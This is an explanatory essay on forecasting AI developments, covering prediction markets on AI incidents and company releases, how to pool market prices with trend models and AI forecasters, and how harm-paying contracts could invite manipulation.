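Two Metaculus questions on AI-enabled cyberattacks have resolved, both No. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The final forecast from 84 people was 0.5 percent. For Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), the final forecast from 132 people was 0.4 percent. Both figures date from shortly before the deadline, so they are weak evidence of how well anyone could forecast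 a cyberattack a year ahead.

Most markets on future AI harms are on Manifold, and these differ in what they count as AI's fault. *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* excludes misuse by people and harm from systems that work as designed. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires the harm to follow directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output, and counts each death as $10 million. *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* covers accidental damage to companies worth over $10 billion by their own agents. *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* is the broadest, since it includes misuse and requires only a finding by a court, a regulator or a major news organisation.

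| Harm | Deadline | Traders | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control costing over $100 million | End of 2026 | 26 | 25% (May 2026) |
| $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths | End of 2026 | 71 | 25% (October 2025) |
| Large company damaged by its own agent | End of 2026 | 7 | 21% |
| 1,000 or more deaths blamed on AI | End of 2035 | 6 | 73% |

These markets are tiny and use play money, and some prices look too high. If no loss-of-control incident cost $100 million between 2022 and May 2026, the Jeffreys rule, with risk growing by a factor of 1.56 a year, gives about a 12 percent chance of one in the rest of 2026, half the market's price. Markets also tend to overprice unlikely outcomes.

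The billion-dollar market's later deadlines were priced at 45 percent for the end of 2027, 54 for 2028, 62 for 2029 and 71 for 2030. These prices imply a chance of 16 to 27 percent in each year, if no such disaster has happened before it. Laplace's rule with constant risk gives 17 to 20 percent, so traders seem to have added little to this simple rule. Their prices could still be consistent with rising risk, since each year without a disaster would be evidence that such disasters are hard to cause.

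Metaculus had similar questions on AI malfunctions before 2032. In late 2025, its forecasters gave an 80 percent chance to an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and a 40 percent chance to one with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. If such events are independent, those probabilities imply an expected 1.6 events that meet the lower thresholds and 0.5 that meet the higher ones. Raising the threshold tenfold for deaths and 200-fold for damage therefore cuts the expected number only to about a third, which implies a very heavy tail. Forecasters may believe the tail is that heavy, or they may just have given a middling probability to a frightening outcome.

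Real-money markets on AI incidents mostly concern the law. One Polymarket contract, on whether American prosecutors will charge an AI with a crime before 2027, traded at 9 cents with about $37,100 of volume. Under the rules in Accrue's *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?*, charges against the company behind the AI don't count, so this price is almost unrelated to how much harm AI causes. Orrery's *OpenAI criminally charged in the US in 2026?* shows a more useful question at 27 cents, but with $86 of liquidity.

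### What a crowd knows and what it can't settle

People can know about incidents that haven't reached any database. Before Mills published her report, staff at the companies and some outside researchers knew about the investigations. Readers could adjust their forecasts on the day it appeared, while a model fitted to past entries could not have reflected the cases until they became public.

Lawyers and reporters have a similar advantage. The database's entry on ChatGPT's alleged role in planning a mass shooting at Florida State University is dated April 2025, but editors added it more than a year later. For driverless cars, the average delay between an event and a report was 170 days. Anyone following a court case can anticipate entries that will be added later but dated to last year. This advantage matters most when a question has a publication deadline. The loss-of-control market requires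 public documentation by December 31, so a trader who knows that a company won't finish its investigation until February has a good reason to sell.

Knowing the editors' habits helps too. Someone who knew that Atherton was searching Kosovo's news would have forecast a higher total for the summer.

Crowds are weaker on rare events because forecasters gain so little from being accurate. If an event has a 2 percent chance, a forecaster who says 1 percent will beat one who says 5 percent by an average of only 0.0008 in Brier score per question. Telling them apart at two standard errors would take about 800 independent questions of that kind, and there are only a handful. Extinction markets are worse still, because a trader who bets on Yes and wins can't collect. *The curve of AI death* says that their prices "trade more like opinion polls".

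The other difficulty is deciding whether AI caused the harm. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* requires AI to be the "primary cause", which its rules compare with being legally or morally at fault. That still leaves a lot to judgment. In the market on 1,000 deaths, commenters asked whether ordinary crashes across a fleet of robotaxis would count toward the total. If so, the question is largely about how many robotaxis will be on the road by 2035, and a forecaster could estimate the deaths from mileage and crash rates. Otherwise, it is about disasters. The price of 73 percent, set by six traders, doesn't show which reading they had in mind.

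Misuse affects the total even more. Of the 148 entries in the summer roundup, 27 involved scams or impersonation and 25 were political influence operations. Only 11 fell under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, so growth in the total is a poor guide to loss of control.

### Contracts that could reward harm

A contract that pays out after a disaster gives its holder a reason to cause one. Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with new JFK airport wager*, reports that Kalshi won approval in July for contracts on flight cancellations, then paused them after critics warned that someone might shut down an airport to win a bet. Kalshi soon listed a narrower contract on whether more than half of the flights into New York's John F. Kennedy airport would be cancelled on October 22 and 23. A conference organiser paid $12,000 for a contract that would pay $3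 million.

Those terms put the price at 0.4 cents per dollar of payout, and low prices make sabotage attractive. At that price, $12,000 would buy 3 million contracts, and raising the chance of mass cancellations from 0.4 to 10 percent would add $288,000 to their value. At 25 cents, $12,000 would buy 48,000 contracts, and an equal rise in the chance would add less than $5,000.

Kalshi limited its airport contract to its thousand or so institutional customers and promised refunds if bomb threats, cyberattacks or laser incidents caused the flight cancellations. The refund rule works for flights because a contract that covers only storms is still useful to a conference organiser. It can't work for a contract on AI-enabled cyberattacks, because it would exclude the event people were betting on.

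A market's wording can give some protection, though. Manifold's loss-of-control market resolves No if the harm came from human misuse, so a trader who bet Yes and deliberately set an agent loose would lose the bet if anyone found out. This safeguard is weak because investigators would have to trace the cause before the market settled.

Exchanges also have reasons to avoid these questions. According to Gambling and the Law, Kalshi refused to pay out in the usual way on a contract about when Iran's supreme leader would leave office, because he was killed and the exchange avoids taking bets on deaths. A real-money contract on deaths from AI would face the same objection, which may be one reason the questions about deaths are on Manifold and Metaculus.

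Nobody seems to have documented a case of someone causing an AI incident to win a bet, and current markets are too small to make doing so very profitable. Higher trading volume would make prices more informative, but it would also increase this risk. A contract on the number of incidents in a database would reward any single act of harm much less, but it would be easy to influence in another way. Since anyone can submit reports, a trader could search local newspapers for genuine old cases and submit enough of them to push the total past the contract's threshold.

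## Choosing and combining forecasts

For a rare incident, a rough yearly rate may be the only forecast available. Most other AI questions have at least two forecasts, often a price and a trend line, and these can be far apart. The earlier checks fit into one procedure:

1. Decide which of the four types the question belongs to, and choose the source to start from before looking at any numbers.
2. Read the rules and convert the price into a probability of the event itself.
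3. Look at the spread and the volume. Treat a price with about $10,000 of trading and a spread above five cents as one person's opinion.
4. If the price jumped without news, look for a dominant holder or a cluster of new accounts, and ask whether anyone could have inside knowledge.
5. If a contract has years to run, drop the price if it lies inside the time-value band for an impossible event.
6. Get a second forecast from a different kind of source.
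7. If the two are within about ten points, average them. If they are further apart, find out why first.

The ten-point limit is a judgment call, but some arithmetic supports it. If the true probability is p, a forecast of q adds (q − p)² to the expected Brier score. The average of two forecasts ten points apart is five points from each, so if either forecast equals p, using the average adds 0.0025, which hardly justifies an afternoon of investigation.

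### Where to start

| Question | Start from | Switch if | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity, up to two years ahead | Trend model | The test is saturated or has changed, or there are fewer than five records | Trend models missed by 8–13 points in back-tests and the 2025 survey's crowd by about 10; crowds mostly guessed too low | Measurement, but on different questions |
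| Dated decision by a company or government | Market price | Trading is thin, or the rules differ a lot from the event | Prices react to company news; survey respondents did no better than chance on OpenAI's ratings | Argument and a few cases |
| Rare event or incident | Yearly rate from past cases | Someone knows of an investigation or court case that will become public in time | Buyers of Kalshi contracts under 10 cents lost over 60 percent | Measurement that low prices are too high; argument that a rate does better |
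| Distant or loosely defined milestone | A range across structural models and expert panels | Part of the milestone is measurable within two years | An impossible event can trade at up to 18 cents five years out; accuracy over one to three years said little about long-run views | Mostly argument |

Without a head-to-head test on AI questions, even the first row is provisional. Comparisons from other fields are mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study in which markets predicted sports results and film revenue only 3 to 6 percent better than simple statistical models. The post argues that this understates the markets' advantage. For American football, the improvement from the model to the market was half as large as the improvement from adding both teams' win–loss records to a model that used only which team was at home.

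*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) reports that a market beat an explicit model one day ahead. Traders can read the official forecast before they bet, so the market price combines the model's forecast with whatever the traders add. Traders in AI markets can read a trend chart too, but in the time-horizon case they bet on results below the trend because they expected a slowdown, which hadn't come by November.

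Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18. As a rough rule, readers can treat a chief executive's predicted date for a capability as the earliest plausible one and allow up to three times as long.

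### Averaging in log-odds

Suppose a market gives 20 percent and a trend model 60 percent, and the model deserves more weight, say 0.7 against 0.3. The usual method is to average the log-odds:

pooled log-odds = 0.3 × ln(0.2 / 0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.6 / 0.4) = −0.13

This converts back to about 47 percent. Averaging the percentages directly gives 48, so the choice of method hardly matters here, though it matters a lot when one forecast is near zero. With equal weights, forecasts of 2 and 50 percent average to 26 percent directly but to 12.5 percent in log-odds.

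Which answer is right depends on how the two sources are related. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out the conditions for each rule. With equal weights:

| Relation between the sources | Rule | 20% and 60% become |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of them fits the situation, and nobody knows which | Average the percentages | 40% |
| Both rely on the same evidence | Average the log-odds | 38% |
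| Each has separate evidence, and both started from 50% | Multiply the odds | 27% |

The first row applies if the dispute is about how a judge will read an ambiguous rule. The second row is the usual case for a benchmark, because traders and modellers look at the same published scores. The third row would apply only if the traders' information were unrelated to the trend.

Tammet and colleagues then simulated bets to see how much a bettor loses by using the wrong rule. They measured losses in bits, where losing one bit halves the bettor's money. In the three simulations where one of these rules was exactly right, log-odds averaging lost at most 0.07 bits per bet, compared with 0.09 for averaging percentages and 0.12 for multiplying odds. So log-odds averaging is the safest choice for someone who thinks one of the three rules applies but can't tell which.

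The method also works for markets with several outcomes, such as which company will lead a leaderboard. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 60, 36 and 4 percent, and another gives them 75, 5 and 20 percent. As odds, these are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. Multiplying the two numbers for each outcome and taking the square root gives 15:3:2, or 75, 15 and 10 percent.

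### How much the weights matter

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, finds that equally weighted averages often outperform elaborate weighting schemes. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle because, in theory, the best possible weights can't do worse than equal ones.

Forecasters have to estimate the best weights from past errors, and work cited in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) shows that these estimates can vary so much that they end up further from the best weights than equal weights are. Sudden changes in the series make this worse, and AI series have had several. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that noise in the original forecasts can swamp even large differences between weighting schemes.

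The best data on combining a market with another forecast come from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which tested an AI forecasting system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater on 1,610 forecasts for well-traded markets in politics, economics and technology. The system's Brier score was 0.126 (lower is better), the market's was 0.111, and a weighted average of the two scored 0.106. The fitted weights were 0.67 for the market and 0.33 for the system, so the system added information even though it was less accurate.

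Those weights didn't carry over to a set of 76 easier market questions. The fitted weights there were nearly the reverse, 0.87 for the system and 0.14 for the market, and the combination did slightly worse than the system alone.

Most of the benefit of combining a market with a model comes from using both, even if the weights are not ideal. For a market at 20 percent and a model at 60 percent, weights from 0.3 to 0.7 on the model give results from 30 to 47 percent. If 47 percent is the correct probability, equal weights add 0.008 to the expected Brier score, while using the market alone adds 0.071.

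A workable rule is to weight two sources equally if both pass the checks, or 0.7 and 0.3 if one is clearly weaker, and to give no weight to a source that fails. These weights are rules of thumb, useful mainly because a forecaster can fix them in advance.

### Pushing an average away from 50 percent

Pooled forecasts tend to be too cautious. If ten people each hold a different piece of evidence for an event, each may say 70 percent, but someone with all the evidence would say more. The standard correction multiplies the pooled log-odds by a number above 1. Alur and colleagues use √3, which earlier researchers had proposed, and this turns 70 percent into 81. On 498 test questions, the correction improved their system's Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. Part of that gain came from correcting language models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 50 percent.

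*Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that when forecasters hold different information, moving their average forecast slightly closer to 0% or 100% is more likely to help than to hurt. A market and a trend line that rely on the same published scores don't meet that condition, so it's better not to adjust their average. Someone who has already corrected a political market's price for being too close to 50 cents shouldn't adjust it again either.

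The correction should also push the average forecast away from the base rate, which often isn't 50 percent. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a place where it rains on 20 percent of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30 percent. The forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the correction should raise the figure. With a factor of √3, pushing away from 20 percent gives 39 percent, while pushing away from 50 percent gives 19 percent. For AI incidents and other rare events, pushing away from 50 percent can therefore move the forecast in the wrong direction.

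### Working out why two forecasts disagree

Suppose the 20 and 60 percent are the forecast probabilities that a benchmark record will pass 90 by the end of June. Averaging them would hide the most useful information, the reason they differ.

The market might know about:

- a lab that has postponed its next model
- a change to the test. The organisers of ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting ability, planned new questions for autumn 2026, and a line through the old scores may not fit the new ones
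- a rule that counts only scores published by the deadline
- faulty answer keys that keep even an excellent model below 90

The trend model is based on past growth, which traders may neglect because the remaining tasks look hard. There may also be few traders, or they may be unwilling to tie up money for a small gain.

A little algebra turns the gap into something a person can check. Suppose the model's 60 percent is right if the next release is on time, and the chance is only 5 percent if it is late. For the market's 20 percent to be right, the chance of a delay, d, must satisfy:

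0.6 × (1 − d) + 0.05 × d = 0.2

That gives d = 0.73, and the next step is to judge whether a delay is really that likely. If the lab has told customers to expect the model in April and nobody has reported a problem, the market is probably wrong, or its traders have some other reason for the price.

Each explanation can be checked in a different way. The test operator's website will show whether the questions have changed. If a rival's model scores on the trend line, the test still has room for higher scores. If the lab lets outside companies try the model in May, a delay becomes unlikely and the price should rise sharply. If none of these checks explains the gap, the forecast should use the source that the table recommends, with the other at a weight of 0.3.

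### A benchmark score six months ahead

One example is the question of whether the record on the Epoch index will be 180 or more on June 5, 2027. The index is a measured quantity, so the forecast starts from the trend. The line fitted in June 2026 gives 179.3 for that day, but models are scored a month after release on average, which lowers the forecast to 177.9. In back-tests, the typical error was 6 points a year ahead, or about 5.6 over 11 months. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a record of 180 or more is 35 percent. Refitting the line with the newest records would be better.

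Now suppose a Manifold market with 30 traders stands at 55 percent. With the same spread, that implies a median of 180.7, only 2.8 points above the trend's. If traders forgot the publication lag, that would explain half the difference. They may also expect the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic to appear in public models, or they may know of a large model due in spring.

A single score before March probably won't show which forecast is better, because record scores typically fall about a point from the trend line and the two forecasts will barely differ by then. Reading the traders' comments is quicker. If they give no specific reason for disagreeing with the trend, the trend gets a weight of 0.7 and this thinly traded market 0.3, for a combined forecast of 41 percent.

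### A company decision next month

Suppose the question on December 5 is whether a certain lab will release its next flagship model by January 31. This is a decision with a deadline, so the forecaster checks the market first. The price is 35 cents, with a two-cent spread and $400,000 of trading. The resolution rules look sound. If the market has a 90 percent chance of resolving Yes after a release and a 5 percent chance without one, the implied probability of a release is still about 35 percent.

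The second source is the lab's release history. The last six gaps between its flagship releases were 90, 120, 130, 150, 160 and 200 days. The latest flagship is 100 days old and will be 157 days old on January 31. Of the five gaps longer than 100 days, three ended within 157 days, which suggests a 60 percent chance of a new flagship by January 31. Five gaps are a weak basis for a forecast, so this estimate gets a weight of 0.3, and the combined forecast is 42 percent.

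The market should get more weight because its price can reflect news that a trend in release dates can't. Alur and colleagues describe a contract on whether xAI would release Grok 4 before the end of 2025. On June 27, Elon Musk announced that the model would come out just after July 4, and the price jumped to between 95 and 99 percent.

The forecast should also fall with each day that passes without a launch. If the chance of a launch is the same each day, 42 percent on December 5 becomes 18 percent by January 10. A price still at 35 cents on that date means either that traders expect a launch late in the month or that nobody has updated their orders. Checking the time of the last trade will help to tell which.

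### AI systems as a third source

AI systems that read the news and give probabilities are now a practical alternative to prediction markets and trend models. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Astral Codex Ten asked one such system, FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a 7 percent chance. A second system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent.

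In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench draws some questions from data series, such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions. But the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions.

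Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. The 2024 forecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated, although randomized trials had shown that teams do better. Some "market" questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really data lookups. *Not So Fast* also cites the institute's finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with the market prices it had been shown.

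Metaculus avoids the first problem by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions in the same season. Its score is 100 times the logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome 18 percent less probability than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the gap was −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of −0.26, with a p-value of 0.935.

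The professionals still led, but by far less than the test can detect. Good Judgment cites earlier Metaculus results in which people won "by a large margin", but that does not describe the 2026 tournaments. The two sides now disagree less than their headlines suggest. Their remaining disagreement is mainly about teams of superforecasters working on unusual questions with little data, which neither test covers well.

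Equal weights work when pooling good sources, but adding bad ones makes the average worse. Wilson reports that a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 in summer 2026, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

Forecasters have also tried to predict this milestone. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat ForecastBench's human baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033 (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*). Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, had extrapolated a linear trend in models' Brier scores and predicted parity with experts before May 2027. The survey's forecasts could still be right, since parity is easier to reach than a clear win, but the trend forecast looks closer.

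AI forecasters seem weakest at forecasting AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that during 2026 AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems with a million-dollar prize. AI has since solved one. He also reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how well a model will score if it comes out in time. For now it makes sense to use AI systems to forecast company and government decisions, but to trust a trend line over them on AI capabilities.

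### When bots set the prices

One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He said he couldn't do it again, because the easy money was gone and similar systems were now competing for what was left.

This should make small markets more accurate. The correction in the earlier thin-market example earned about $10, so it becomes just about worthwhile when a forecast costs $8.

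When AI bots trade in a market, its price and an AI forecast are less independent. Maresca cites a result that, for traders who maximise expected log wealth, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by budget. Suppose bots hold 40 percent of the money in a market, and a reader gives the price a weight of 0.67 and an AI forecast 0.33. The AI view then has a total weight of 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.4, or about 0.6. Many of these systems also run on the same few language models, so they may make the same mistakes.

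Bots that copy the market price make the problem worse. Suppose bots hold 60 percent of the money and their evidence points to 60 percent, while the other traders believe 40. If the bots trade on their evidence alone, the price is 52. If they weight the current price at four-fifths and their own evidence at one-fifth, the price settles at about 45 and leaves out most of their evidence. Training could also teach bots to copy the price. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses market prices as the best stand-in for true probabilities when it doesn't use actual outcomes. If bots trained that way then set the prices, an error in the price could pass into the next generation of bots, and from them back into the price.

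A reader can partly avoid this by using an AI forecaster that can't see market prices, then averaging the forecasts separately. Alur and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites for this purpose. It also helps to include a plain trend line in the average, since its forecast doesn't change when the market moves.

### The case for using one source

Someone who can choose the weights can combine forecasts of 20 and 60 percent into any number in between. Without lying, a manager can find equally good reasons to trust the market if they want to delay a project or the model if they want to start it.

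The Astral Codex Ten blogger asked two AI systems about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause to which his own movement had committed money and effort. They gave 1 and 2.2 percent. He decided that the question was outside the range that such systems are good at, and admitted that it looked bad to reject them the first time they challenged his views. He may well be right about the systems. Wishful weighting is hard to spot because people can have sound reasons for discounting a forecast they dislike.

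The gain from combining forecasts is small enough that a biased adjustment can cancel it. In the largest test by Alur and colleagues, adding the AI system to the market improved the Brier score by 0.005. If the combined forecast is right, moving it seven percentage points towards what someone hopes for worsens the expected score by about as much, since 0.07² is about 0.005. Someone who expects to be tempted to adjust the forecast, or who has to defend it to people who want a different number, may do better to choose one source by question type and report its forecast unchanged.

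Relying on a single source is riskier when that source could be badly wrong, as a trend line can be after a test changes. As a compromise, a team can write down, before looking at any forecast, which sources it will use, how it will weight them and what would justify changing either. It can also ask someone with no stake in the decision to set the weights.
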